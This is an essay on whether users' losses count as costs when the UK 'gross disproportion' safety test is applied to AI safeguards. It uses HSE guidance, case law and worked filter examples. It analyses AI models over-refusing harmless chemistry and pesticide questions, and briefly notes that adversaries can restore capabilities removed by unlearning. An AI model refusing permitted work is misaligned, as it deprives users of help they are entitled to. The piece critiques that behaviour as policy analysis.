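# Lost capability and forgone user benefits as costs in gross disproportion tests for AI safeguards

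## The gross disproportion test and the costs an AI safeguard can impose

The gross disproportion test in British health and safety law requires a person or body that creates a risk, called the duty-holder, to take a safety measure unless the sacrifice it involves is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test comes from a 1949 coal mining case, and inspectors now also use it for chemical plants and nuclear power stations.

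Applying the gross disproportion test to AI means deciding whether users' losses count against a safeguard, a question mine owners seldom faced. Suppose a company adds a filter to its AI model that blocks most requests for help making nerve agents, but also blocks some harmless requests, such as those from chemistry students or people asking about pesticides. If these users' losses count, the developer can cite them as a reason to leave the filter off. If they don't, the test would treat a filter that ruins the model for a tenth of its users as nearly free, so long as those users keep paying.

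### The wording of the test

*Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from the advice charity CASCAIDr, sets out the statute behind the decision. Two sections of the Coal Mines Act 1911 together required a mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, the underground roadway that miners use to get to and from work. An owner who breached this otherwise absolute duty was liable unless they proved that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid or prevent the breach.

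In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", involved in the measures to avert it. The owner discharges the burden of proof by showing a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The owner must therefore still take the measures if the sacrifice equals the risk or is only somewhat larger.

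Asquith named the kinds of sacrifice but did not say whose sacrifice he meant. The owner does the computing, which suggests he meant the owner's. But the sacrifice is the one "involved in the measures", and a measure can involve sacrifices by other people. In a mine the two readings mostly give the same answer, because the owner buys the props and pays the men who set them. In an AI service they give different answers. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, adopts the narrow reading, under which only the duty-holder's costs count. Other decision-makers take a wider view. Courts deciding how much care was reasonable may weigh an activity's social utility (its public value), and medicines regulators judge whether a product's benefits to its users outweigh its harms (a benefit-risk assessment).

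The general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 now centre on what is "reasonably practicable". Risk specialists know the term through the abbreviation ALARP. A risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" when the duty-holder has taken every reasonably practicable measure against it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, gives two extreme cases. Spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1m to prevent a major explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

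HSE distinguishes the gross disproportion test from an exercise in balancing costs and benefits. A standard cost-benefit analysis puts all costs and benefits into one unit, usually money, gives no extra weight to safety, and supports a measure only if its benefits outweigh its costs. Under ALARP, the duty-holder must adopt the measure even if its costs exceed its benefits, unless they are grossly disproportionate to them.

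### How much is gross?

HSE expresses that point as a disproportion factor: the number of times costs may exceed safety benefits before the disproportion counts as gross. A duty-holder may decline a measure when

cost ÷ safety benefit > disproportion factor.

The checklist uses the example of an invented chemical plant with a 25-year life. One of its processes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year. To find the benefit of removing that risk, HSE multiplies the number of casualties by the value of preventing each one, then by the yearly probability, then by 25.

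| Harm from an explosion | People | Value of preventing one case (2003) | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

On these values an explosion would do about £37m of harm. But the chance of one during the plant's whole life is only 1 in 4,000, which is how £37m shrinks to £9,283. HSE thinks a factor above 10 unlikely here, even with consequences this severe, and so it puts the most that the company might reasonably have to spend at about £93,000. A company that wants to stop at a lower figure has to justify the smaller factor. (The sum ignores inflation and discounting.)

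HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis include the same factor of 10 among their rules of thumb, which come from HSE's submission to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public it proposed 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. Applied to the chemical plant's £9,283, those factors would set ceilings of roughly £28,000, £19,000 and £93,000. HSE's nuclear directorate, now the separate Office for Nuclear Regulation, took the Sizewell figures as its starting point, and HSE's directorate for hazardous installations used similar ones. But HSE has no formula for "gross", and it reports that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what should go into the judgement.

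The regulator's numbers probably do not fit Asquith's wording. A risk worth half as much as the sacrifice is hardly "insignificant in relation to" it, and even a risk worth a tenth as much is hard to describe that way. Read literally, Asquith's sentence would require more of duty-holders than the regulator does.

Probability also matters more to the result than the choice of factor. HSE's example of an explosion that could kill 150 people leaves out how likely the explosion is. At £1,336,800 a death and a factor of 10, the company must spend the £1m only if the measure reduces the chance of that explosion by at least 1 in 2,000. If the chance were 1 in 4,000, as it is over the chemical plant's lifetime, £1m would be about 20 times the benefit from the deaths prevented, and the "obviously proportionate" measure would fail HSE's test at that factor. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain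 by a factor of 3 or more, and that a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that is not a compelling reason to reject a measure, unless the duty-holder has already used the extreme values. For the chemical plant, this makes it uncertain whether any cost between £93,000 and about £280,000 is grossly disproportionate.

HSE does not rely on a calculation alone. A duty-holder cannot use one to justify an intolerable risk, or to argue against established good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably at least as effective. In most cases, inspectors compare what the duty-holder does with recognised good practice. They work from first principles, comparing risk with sacrifice directly, when a case is complex or when no relevant good practice exists, as HSE says may happen with a new technology. One firm's unusually high standard does not bind other firms until HSE has evaluated it and recognised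 it as good practice. By the same reasoning, one AI developer's strict filter would not by itself oblige other developers to adopt one.

### What an AI safeguard costs, and who pays

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. The term combines losses that fall on different people.

| Cost | Example | Who bears it |
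|---|---|---|
| Computing and staff | A second model checks every request, and engineers maintain it | The developer, or its customers if prices rise |
| Lost sales | Customers cancel or move to a rival | The developer |
| Over-refusal | A harmless question about pesticides gets no answer | The user who asked |
| Withheld features | The model cannot run code or act on websites | Users who wanted the feature, and the developer if it would have sold |
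| Weaker performance | The model makes more mistakes after the developer removes training data | All users, and people who rely on their work |
| Later release | Extra testing puts a launch back by three months | People waiting for the model, and the developer, which earns nothing from it meanwhile |

An AI safeguard's computing and staff costs correspond to the installation, operation and training costs that HSE already accepts, and no one disputes that they should count. Capability loss is a reduction in what a system can or will do for legitimate users. It includes over-refusal (refusing a request that is in fact harmless), withheld features and weaker performance. The forgone user benefit is the value those users lose as a result. It is smaller than it first appears because it excludes whatever they recover by other means. For example, a student who rewords a blocked question and gets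 the answer a minute later loses only that minute.

Lost sales are a poor measure of that loss. The developer loses no revenue when a subscriber meets a pointless refusal every week but keeps paying. If she cancels, the developer loses her fee but she saves it, so adding the fee to the full value she placed on the service counts the same money twice. Some of the loss also never passes through the developer's accounts. If a doctor uses the model to read trial results faster, her patients gain without being customers. Their gain and the doctor's own are both third-party benefits, meaning gains from the risky activity that go to someone other than the duty-holder.

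One safeguard can impose several of these costs together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) discusses the difficulties of filtering training data to try to stop a model from learning dangerous things. These include expense, filtering errors, poorer datasets, the many languages of internet text and the cultural biases of content moderation. The developer pays for the filtering, but users bear the effects of the errors and poorer data, probably unequally, since a filter that works badly in some languages will take more from the people who speak them. The paper also reports emerging evidence that filtering may leave models robustly lacking knowledge of complex fields such as science and engineering, though it does not do the same for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. If that evidence holds up, filtering works best in fields where legitimate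 users may lose a good deal.

The same review describes machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing a harmful capability after training. These methods suppress the capability in most situations, but an adversarial user can easily restore it by prompting, retraining or otherwise attacking the model. If unlearning also removes useful knowledge, honest users lose that knowledge because they will seldom try to recover it, while the users it was meant to stop may regain the dangerous capability. The safeguard then loses part of its benefit but still imposes most of its cost.

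Suspending a whole system temporarily resembles releasing it late, except that users have already built work around it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Although the government imposed this suspension, one that a developer chose as a safeguard would also deprive the company of sales and its customers of the tool.

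Some invented figures show how much depends on whose losses count. Say that the nerve agent filter prevents £1m of expected harm a year, costs the developer £2m a year to run, and costs users £15m a year in harmless requests refused, after allowing for workarounds. On the developer's costs alone the ratio is 2, and the developer must fit the filter under any of the Sizewell factors. With users' losses added the ratio is 17, and the developer may leave it off under all of them. No dispute about the right factor between 2 and 10 would change either answer. (Putting a figure on the £15m is a problem of its own.)

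### Why the test applies only by analogy

No law known to be in force at the end of November 2026 imposes the gross disproportion test specifically on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The 1974 Act binds an AI company in Britain as it does any other employer, but it does not regulate which questions a model may answer. Treating the developer as the duty-holder for its model's safeguards is an argument by analogy.

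The European Union comes closest to a general rule on how much risk is acceptable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the EU's AI Act places special obligations on providers of the most advanced models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code requires providers to apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin for uncertainty. These criteria limit the risk itself, whereas the *Edwards* test weighs risk against sacrifice. In the United States, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has passed nothing comparable. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI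 firms, which is closer to the British approach.

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced mandatory duties for frontier developers, including a duty to identify and manage serious risks. The announcement came without draft legislation, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman. The same day, the government released the recommendations of a review, which suggested a new criminal offence for cases where a model does harm that its company failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. If Parliament enacts that phrase, courts will have to decide what makes a step reasonable, and a developer could argue that a step was unreasonable because it crippled its product. Later in November, So (2026) reported in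 *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* that a separate law on online services had passed. The services in that bill include AI chatbots, social media and games, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. Whatever standard the law sets applies to online services, not to frontier developers as such.

The analogy has some support even without a law, because ALARP already appears in IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques. But it is difficult to estimate the risk that a safeguard would reduce. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier developers mostly set capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger particular safeguards, and do not estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. For some dangers, such as loss of control over an AI system, there is no relevant historical record on which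 to base an estimate. Nobody can give a figure equivalent to the chemical plant's 1 in 100,000, and Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions this uncertain.

That objection applies more to the arithmetic than to the test. Asquith's sentence contains no factor, and HSE accepts that common sense and professional judgement can often settle a comparison without one. A low-cost filter that plainly removes a serious danger would pass whatever numbers were used. The test is harder to apply when a safeguard deprives users of substantial benefits to remove a risk that no one can yet measure.

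## British regulators' rule that only the duty-holder's costs count

HSE's narrow reading of "sacrifice" is based on one line of its cost-benefit checklist, where HSE tells inspectors that costs to other parties, such as members of the public, "should not be counted". Applied to AI, that line excludes most of what users lose because of a safeguard.

Despite this rule, HSE's other cost rules allow some user losses to count when they affect the developer's accounts, and its rule on transferred risk allows losses of health and safety to count.

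### Whose losses get into the calculation

In its principles and guidelines for inspectors, HSE defines the sacrifice as what duty-holders incur as a consequence of taking the measure. An AI filter would then produce entries like these:

| Effect of the filter | Does it count as a cost? |
|---|---|
| A subscriber cancels | Yes: her fee, less what the developer spent on serving her |
| A subscriber meets refusals but keeps paying | No |
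| A free user gets no answer | No |
| The developer's own engineers work more slowly with a weakened model | Yes, as lost productivity |
| A customer's engineers work more slowly with it | No, unless the customer pays less |

HSE counts benefits much more broadly than costs. It says the benefits should include every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community, and may include the avoided cost of emergency call-outs and evacuations. Savings to taxpayers can therefore count as a benefit of a measure, even though any expense it imposes on them is left out of its costs.

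There is a decent case for this asymmetry. Whoever creates a risk is supposed to pay for controlling it, and so has an obvious motive to exaggerate what control would cost. Losses to the public are the easiest to exaggerate because no invoices record them. If a developer claimed that its filter caused chemistry students £15m a year in losses, the claim would be very hard to check, and the developer would be using it to save its own money.

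The exclusion probably also does less damage in manufacturing than it would in AI. If a new guard slows a biscuit factory, the income it loses from selling fewer biscuits counts as a cost, and most of its customers buy another brand. AI companies often charge nothing or a flat monthly fee, so refusing a request seldom affects their income.

This rule has an odd consequence for developers that let anyone download their models for free, because they have no subscriptions to lose. On a strict reading, if a loss of capability would cost a company £10m in cancelled subscriptions, the same loss would cost a charity with an identical free model almost nothing, so the charity would have to accept safeguards that the company could decline.

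### Slower machines and oil left in the ground

HSE counts continuing productivity losses that result directly from a measure, such as a new guard that makes a machine less efficient. The closest equivalent in AI is a second model that checks every request, so that the same chips serve fewer customers. A safeguard that makes the model produce more mistakes is less similar, because the developer still produces as many answers but its customers get worse ones.

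Whether such a loss counts can depend on who imposes the restriction. According to its January 2026 board minutes, HSE holds that duty-holders must manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from the use of AI (HSE, 2026). A warehouse that slows down its AI scheduling tool to protect its packers is therefore the duty-holder and can count its own lost output. If the tool's developer imposes the same limit on all its customers, the warehouse loses the same output, but the loss does not count because it falls on someone other than the duty-holder.

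HSE treats temporary losses more strictly. A duty-holder may count the business it loses in a shutdown solely to install the measure. But if lost production is a strong reason for not acting, HSE expects the duty-holder to show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the balance. An AI developer could seldom count much lost business from taking a model offline to add a filter if it could add the filter in next month's scheduled update.

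HSE does not treat postponed production as lost. Oil that stays in the field while engineers work on a platform is still there afterwards, so the company may count only "interest" on the delayed income, plus an allowance for operating costs during the work and for any increase in operating costs at the end of the field's life. HSE limits this treatment to plants whose life depends on operating time rather than the calendar.

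A late AI model could fall on either side of that line. Suppose a model will earn £40m a month for 12 months, until its successor replaces it, and extra safety testing delays its launch by three months. If the successor also slips by three months, the developer still gets its £480m, but three months later. At 3.5% a year, the interest lost on that sum is £4.2m. (HSE gives 3.5% as the lowest rate for discounting future costs, on 2003 figures. A technology company would probably claim a higher one.) If the successor arrives on its original date, the developer permanently loses three months of sales, worth £120m, less whatever it saves by not running the model.

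The claimed sacrifice is nearly thirty times larger in one case than in the other, a wider gap than any argument over the disproportion factor is likely to produce. A permanent loss is more plausible for AI than for oil, because a model loses value as competitors release better ones. But a developer that sets its own release schedule partly controls whether the successor is delayed, and HSE's insistence on sensible scheduling suggests that inspectors should ask about this. Neither figure includes losses to people who would have used the model in those three months.

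### Savings, extras and poor companies

A duty-holder must deduct its own savings from the cost of a measure. HSE treats these savings as reductions in cost, not as safety benefits, which matters because the disproportion factor multiplies only the benefits. If a safeguard costs £12m, saves the developer £3m on staff who deal with abuse of the model, and prevents £1m of harm, the net cost is £9m. At a factor of 10, the developer must therefore adopt the measure, whereas it could have declined at £12m. If the £3m counted as a safety benefit instead, the ratio of costs to benefits would be only 3, and the saving would have ten times the weight.

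HSE also admits only costs that are necessary and sufficient for reducing the risk. It rules out "gold plating" and wants the duty-holder to show that the costs it claims relate only to a safety measure. Both conditions would reduce what a developer could claim for over-refusal. A company that has its model refuse crude jokes to protect its brand can't count business lost from annoyed customers as a safety cost. And if a carefully tuned filter would stop the same attacks with a third as many mistaken refusals, the cancellations caused by the other two thirds are not a necessary cost of stopping attacks. The developer can claim the cost of the narrowest filter that stops the attacks, including the extra engineering it needs.

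That protects users from carelessness, but not from a small gain in safety that makes the product much less useful to them. Where several options pass the gross disproportion test, HSE requires the one that leaves the least risk, and it will not accept a less protective option just because it is significantly cheaper. For example, a blunt filter might stop 99% of attempts to get help with nerve agents and refuse 30% of harmless chemistry questions, while a precise one stops 98% and refuses 2%. If the two cost the developer about the same, and few users cancel, the developer must choose the blunt filter. The extra refusals don't count as gold plating, because they come with another percentage point of protection.

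HSE disregards both a company's ability to afford a measure and the financial viability of a particular project, because it wants to treat duty-holders equally. A start-up with £3m of revenue would have to buy the same £2m filter as one of the largest technology companies if their models posed the same risk. This is a sensible rule for people who might be harmed, since advice on nerve agents is no less dangerous when it comes from a small firm. But the free model described above fits poorly with the aim of equal treatment, because the way a developer charges can decide whether its capability loss counts at all.

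### A refusal that costs the developer nothing

Free users are the hardest case. When a model refuses a free user's question, the developer loses no fee and usually saves some computing, because a refusal is shorter than a full answer. The offset rule deducts that saving from the cost of the safeguard, so each mistaken refusal slightly lowers that cost.

Taken literally, the test counts no cost when a developer refuses a whole subject to free users. The ratio of cost to safety benefit is then zero, so the developer would have to refuse the subject if doing so reduced the risk at all. The developer could try to show that free users are worth something to it, for instance because 1 in 50 later subscribes, but that would count only the future subscribers and leave out what the other 49 lost.

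HSE doesn't expect duty-holders to deal with hazards that are not a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. British regulators also recognise a "broadly acceptable" region of very low risk. The UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce explains in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that risks in this region must still be ALARP, but that regulators will not push to reduce them further. These limits would spare a developer from addressing remote dangers, but they depend entirely on the size of the risk. They would apply in the same way whether a million people were refused a joke or legal advice.

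So for free services, mostly the developer's wish to keep its users limits over-refusal, and the test adds no protection. That may be enough where competition is strong, but it is less likely to be enough when every developer restricts the same function, because users then can't switch to a developer that offers it and no developer loses them.

### What is the essence of a general-purpose model?

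HSE makes one exception, which protects the activity itself. If "the very essence or ethos of the business" could not be achieved without a particular design, HSE says that it could not stop the undertaking by rejecting that design, depending on the legal context and the circumstances. The question is then how to make the risks of that design ALARP. HSE expects such cases to be rare because most businesses can achieve their essence in several ways. On a smaller scale, HSE says it may have to accept a process with more dangerous components if only those components will make the products essential to the undertaking.

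The exception applies mainly at the design stage, which HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in design* describes as running from the choice of concept to the detailed specification. For an AI developer, this would be when it decides what the model is for and what to train it on.

Specialised AI products fit the exception fairly well. A company that sells a model for testing its clients' computer security can hardly stop it from finding and exploiting security flaws. A model for toxicologists has to provide information about poisons. In both cases the inspector would have to accept the dangerous function and assess the safeguards around it, such as checking who the customers are and keeping records of what they ask.

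The exception is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the answer depends on how broadly one describes the business. If its essence is to be a useful assistant across many subjects, no single subject is essential, and a model that won't discuss nerve agents is plainly still a general-purpose model. Defining its essence as answering any question would bring every refusal under the exception, which can't be right given how rare HSE expects these cases to be.

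The second description is better, but under it a developer could remove nerve agents, then pesticides, then most of organic chemistry, then much of medicine, without any single step removing the essence of the product. Eventually the product would no longer be general, and an inspector who judged each restriction separately would miss this. HSE tells duty-holders to consider the "full picture" of risk and not to take hazards in isolation. Considering restrictions together in the same way would catch the problem.

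Some functions are more essential to a general-purpose model than any subject is. A model that couldn't follow instructions in ordinary language would not be general-purpose. Writing code probably comes next, at least for developers whose customers mostly buy the model to write software. Acting on websites without supervision is less essential, since a model that only answers questions is still a recognisable product that many people would pay for.

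Even a successful claim under HSE's exception protects users only indirectly. The exception concerns the duty-holder's undertaking, so it does not cover a function that millions of people value but that is marginal to the business. It also does not justify an intolerable risk. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a guide to how it makes decisions, HSE says that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits.

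### When a safeguard moves the risk to someone else

HSE does look beyond the duty-holder when a user's loss is a loss of health or safety. How it treats that loss depends on whether the measure moves the existing hazard or creates a different one.

If a factory installs a fan that blows fumes away from its workers and into the street, the public breathes the same fumes, so HSE subtracts the added risk to the public from the benefit to the workers. Scaffold fans, the sloping platforms that catch falling objects, protect passers-by, but scaffolders risk a fall when they put them up. Because falling from a height is a separate hazard, the duty-holder must provide the fans and also make the scaffolders' work as safe as is reasonably practicable. It should leave the fans off only if the risk to the scaffolders, once controlled, is greater than the controlled risk to the public.

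Suppose a farm worker spills pesticide on his skin and asks a model what to do, but the nerve agent filter blocks his question. Many pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents, so one could call this the same hazard and subtract the risk to him from the filter's benefit. One could also treat deliberate attack and accidental spillage as different hazards, in which case the developer would fit the filter but deal separately with the danger to him, perhaps by having every such refusal give the number of a poisons service. Separate treatment seems better for users because it obliges the developer to do something for them, rather than only slightly reducing the filter's calculated benefit.

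The subtraction can still greatly reduce what the developer must spend. Suppose the filter prevents £1m of harm and the disproportion factor is 10, so the developer must spend up to £10m. If the filter also causes £300,000 of harm to the health of refused users, the net benefit is £700,000 and the limit falls to £7m. Each pound of harm to their health therefore counts as much as £10 of the developer's money. If refused users instead lose £300,000 worth of convenience, the limit stays at £10m.

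A refusal may not transfer a risk at all. In HSE's examples the measure itself exposes somebody to risk, as when the fan puts fumes in the street or the platform sends a scaffolder up a ladder. A refusal leaves the farm worker where he would have been had the model never existed. The best reply relies on HSE's baseline. HSE measures both risk and sacrifice from the present situation, or, for something newly built, from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. If people already depend on a model for first aid advice, a developer that withdraws it makes them worse off than they are now, but there is much less transferred risk to subtract if the developer never offered the advice.

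Whether an added risk counts also depends on how far the duty-holder controls it. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular for inspectors of hazardous installations, discusses a site that switched from bulk storage to drums, which reduced the risk to people outside but increased it for the operators who changed the drums. Inspectors were to consider the added risk only to the extent that the duty-holder controlled it. A developer controls what its model refuses and what the refusal tells the user to do next, but not whether the user then telephones a doctor or follows bad advice from a website.

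### How far the rule binds anyone

None of this guidance binds a court. HSE wrote it for inspectors and says that the courts decide whether a duty-holder has complied, looking at all the relevant circumstances. Because there is so little case law beyond *Edwards*, HSE's exclusion of the public's costs is an interpretation. It is reasonable, but a developer could ask a court to take a broader view and cite negligence cases in which judges have weighed an activity's social utility.

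Judges have already questioned a more prominent part of HSE's approach. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a judgment from the UK's highest court in 2011, *Baker v Quantum*, which called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. That criticism concerns how large the disproportion must be. It doesn't say whose costs belong in the comparison, though it does show that a court may prefer the statute to a long-standing official reading of it. (Nail's firm, Burges Salmon, lobbied the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to replace the test, and the Taskforce recommended doing so in terms that he calls substantively identical to the firm's own.)

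On a page updated in June 2025, HSE says it is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors and refers readers to the National Archive for the "historical" version. It has since marked the drums circular as withdrawn.

The rule still applies, at least for nuclear power. The UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), which sets out the joint position of the nuclear industry and its regulators, says that only the risk and sacrifice associated with the duty-holder's own business are relevant to compliance with ALARP. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which the Taskforce published two days earlier, is slightly more flexible. It too says that ALARP does not explicitly include wider benefits to society, but adds that regulators have sometimes used the word "trouble" in judging, for example, whether a nuclear plant should keep operating. An AI developer might use the same word to argue that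 its users' losses count. In 2026 the government responded to the Taskforce by promising to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. The definition could settle whose costs count, or only how large they must be.

### What a regulator may weigh that a duty-holder may not

HSE considers a wider range of factors when it writes regulations than it expects companies to consider when they comply. In the preface to *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE says that safety measures must be balanced against the costs arising or the "benefits forgone". It adds that it generally applies much broader boundaries in assessing risks than it expects duty-holders to apply.

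The costs that HSE considers when it regulates, set out in Appendix 3, are only slightly broader. HSE again begins with costs that duty-holders unavoidably incur, and again excludes deluxe measures and ability to pay. One difference is that it generally values those costs by the economic resources involved. This usually gives the same figure as the duty-holder's bill, though HSE allows that some cases may need another method. Using another method would not bring in free users' loss when help is withheld, even though an economist could argue that such help needs one because it has value but no price. The method only changes how HSE values a duty-holder's costs, and the free users' loss is not among them.

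Regulators consider the public's benefits later, in the judgement that follows the cost-benefit analysis. For HSE, this analysis informs a decision about regulation but does not determine it, and the final decision may also consider wider political and equity issues. HSE also defines a "tolerable" risk as one that society is willing to live with to secure certain benefits. So an activity's benefits help to decide whether it is allowed, and much less often how many precautions people must take when carrying it out.

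Nuclear regulation most clearly separates the assessment of an activity's benefits from the assessment of the operator's costs. Before anyone may use ionising radiation in a new way, the UK government requires an assessment of whether the benefit to individuals or society outweighs the harm to health, a step called regulatory justification. The operator must then make the risk ALARP, and only its own sacrifice counts in that test. The UK government explains that the Office for Nuclear Regulation can consider some wider factors in its overall decision, and may decide against enforcement even where an operator has not fully complied. Environmental regulators use a different standard, "best available techniques", under which wider social and economic factors help determine whether an operator has complied.

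The rule can exclude large costs to the public. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. If a safety measure delays the reactor by a year, the extra emissions affect practically everyone, but regulators cannot take them into account in an individual decision. The Taskforce does not ask regulators to do so, but it wants the government to consider such benefits when deciding how much nuclear risk is tolerable and what counts as disproportionate.

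An AI regulator that followed this pattern would count users' losses when it wrote the rules, but a developer would leave them out when applying those rules. HSE lets a duty-holder who follows recognised good practice skip the explicit weighing of risks and costs, because someone already weighed them when the practice was established. An AI regulator could therefore settle the choice between the blunt and the precise nerve agent filter in advance, with a standard that set both a minimum share of attacks stopped and a maximum share of harmless questions refused. Free users could give their views at that stage, although the developer's own calculation would leave out their losses. The developer would still owe the underlying legal duty, and a court could find that a stricter filter had been reasonably practicable.

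## Court decisions that weigh the public value of a risky activity

HSE leaves the public's losses out of the duty-holder's calculation, but judges in negligence cases have long counted benefits to other people. Negligence law lets an injured person claim damages from someone who failed to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the purpose of the risky activity.

Lord Justice Asquith said in *Daborn v Bath Tramways* in 1946, three years before he gave the gross disproportion test in *Edwards*, that a court may consider "the importance of the end to be served", and that a sufficiently important purpose "justifies the assumption of abnormal risk". The leading judgment in the Court of Appeal's *Humphrey v Aegis Defence Services Ltd and another* (2016) quotes these words. Asquith's sentence in *Edwards* sets risk only against money, time or trouble, and doesn't mention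 the purpose of mining the coal. Perhaps he thought the two tests differed, or didn't need the point in a case about the roof of a mine.

In *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), Lord Justice Denning said that the risk must be balanced against "the end to be achieved", and that saving life or limb justifies considerable risk. He had no doubt that the injured employee would have won if the same accident had happened in a commercial business without an emergency. But he thought that fire engines and ambulances should stop at red lights, because the danger of driving through them was too great to be justified even by their purpose.

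The House of Lords, then the highest court, took the same approach in *Tomlinson v Congleton* (2003), holding that judges deciding what care was reasonable must consider the activity's social value as well as the cost of precautions. Parliament later passed section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which concerns "desirable" activities, but it may have changed little. The trial judge in *Humphrey* agreed with both sides' barristers that the section added nothing to *Tomlinson*, at least in that case.

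### An unfit interpreter and a dropped stretcher

Dwayne Humphrey, a former marine, worked for Aegis, a private company that protected people rebuilding Iraq after the 2003 war. Each of its escort teams had three contractors, all former servicemen, and an Iraqi interpreter. Every team periodically did a fitness exercise in full kit. They walked quickly for about 250 metres, met a pretend enemy, withdrew under mock fire and carried a loaded stretcher for 500 metres, all within 13 minutes.

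On 9 August 2009 an interpreter doing his first such exercise grew tired and let go of the stretcher without warning. Humphrey, who was holding the other back handle, took the extra weight and wrenched his left shoulder. He sued Aegis for letting an unfit man take part.

The trial judge accepted much of his case but dismissed the claim. The interpreter was below the minimum acceptable level of fitness, and another interpreter had previously dropped out of a stretcher exercise for the same reason. There was a "modest but not unrealistic" risk of this kind of accident, though the foreseeable harm was only a minor soft tissue injury. But interpreters were essential to the reconstruction and very scarce. If Aegis had rejected those who were less fit than the contractors, it would have had too few for the teams to function and for the work to continue at the required pace.

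On appeal, Humphrey's barrister argued that social utility counts only if the precaution would stop the activity altogether. He relied on *Tomlinson*, where Lord Hoffmann contrasted two earlier cases. One involved a derelict boat that did nobody any good, and the other a cricket club that could have eliminated the risk of hitting balls into a neighbour's garden only by giving up cricket. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Justice Moore-Bick said that it "puts the matter too high", because Lord Hoffmann was only illustrating that social utility is a factor, along with the likelihood and gravity of harm.

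Most AI safeguards make a service slower, narrower or less accurate rather than ending it. If the barrister had been right, a developer could have cited its users' losses only when a safeguard threatened to close the product down. After *Humphrey*, a partial loss can count in negligence. It seems a delay can too, since the trial judge was concerned about the pace of reconstruction and not just whether it happened. The decision also softens Denning's distinction between profit and saving life, because the judges weighed the value of Aegis's work to Iraq even though Aegis was a business.

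The case is less helpful to a developer whose model could cause serious harm. Humphrey's barrister could not say precisely what further test Aegis should have used, and the interpreter had not seemed distressed enough during the exercise that anyone should have withdrawn him. A precaution that vague would be hard to insist on even if the activity had little public value. Because the injury was small and the precaution doubtful, the judges didn't have to decide how much public value would excuse a grave risk. *Humphrey* might therefore help a developer whose model occasionally gives bad advice about lifting furniture, but it would help much less if the developer had left out a well-tested filter against nerve agents.

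### An ambulance crew and a patient who could not wait

The risk to the employee was much greater in *King v Sussex Ambulance* (2002). King and a colleague were carrying an elderly patient down the stairs of a cottage in a chair when the colleague lost his grip. King took the full weight and suffered an injury that ended his career. The only alternative anyone suggested was for the fire brigade to remove an upstairs window and lift the patient out by crane.

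King sued in negligence and under the Manual Handling Operations Regulations 1992, which require employers to take "appropriate steps" to reduce the risk of injury from lifting to the lowest level reasonably practicable. The trial judge found in his favour, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on both claims.

Lady Justice Hale's reasons included how the precaution, a fire brigade rescue, would affect the patient. Such a rescue is slow, can upset patients and does not suit every medical condition, and this man needed a response within an hour. He was neither the duty-holder nor the employee whom the regulations protected, yet his interests were part of the reason a claim under those regulations failed.

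They relied on the word "appropriate" to do so, however. Hale held that calling the fire brigade was not an appropriate measure, so she did not have to decide whether a patient's distress is part of the sacrifice in the *Edwards* test. The main duties in the 1974 Act require an employer to ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", with no separate test of whether a step is appropriate. A developer that relied on *King* by analogy would need to show that the same considerations are relevant to what is "reasonably practicable".

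Hale discussed social utility itself only when she considered negligence. Moving the patient was hazardous but had "considerable social utility", and the ambulance service had to respond. She contrasted the service with a furniture removal firm, which can and should refuse a job that would expose its staff to unacceptable risk.

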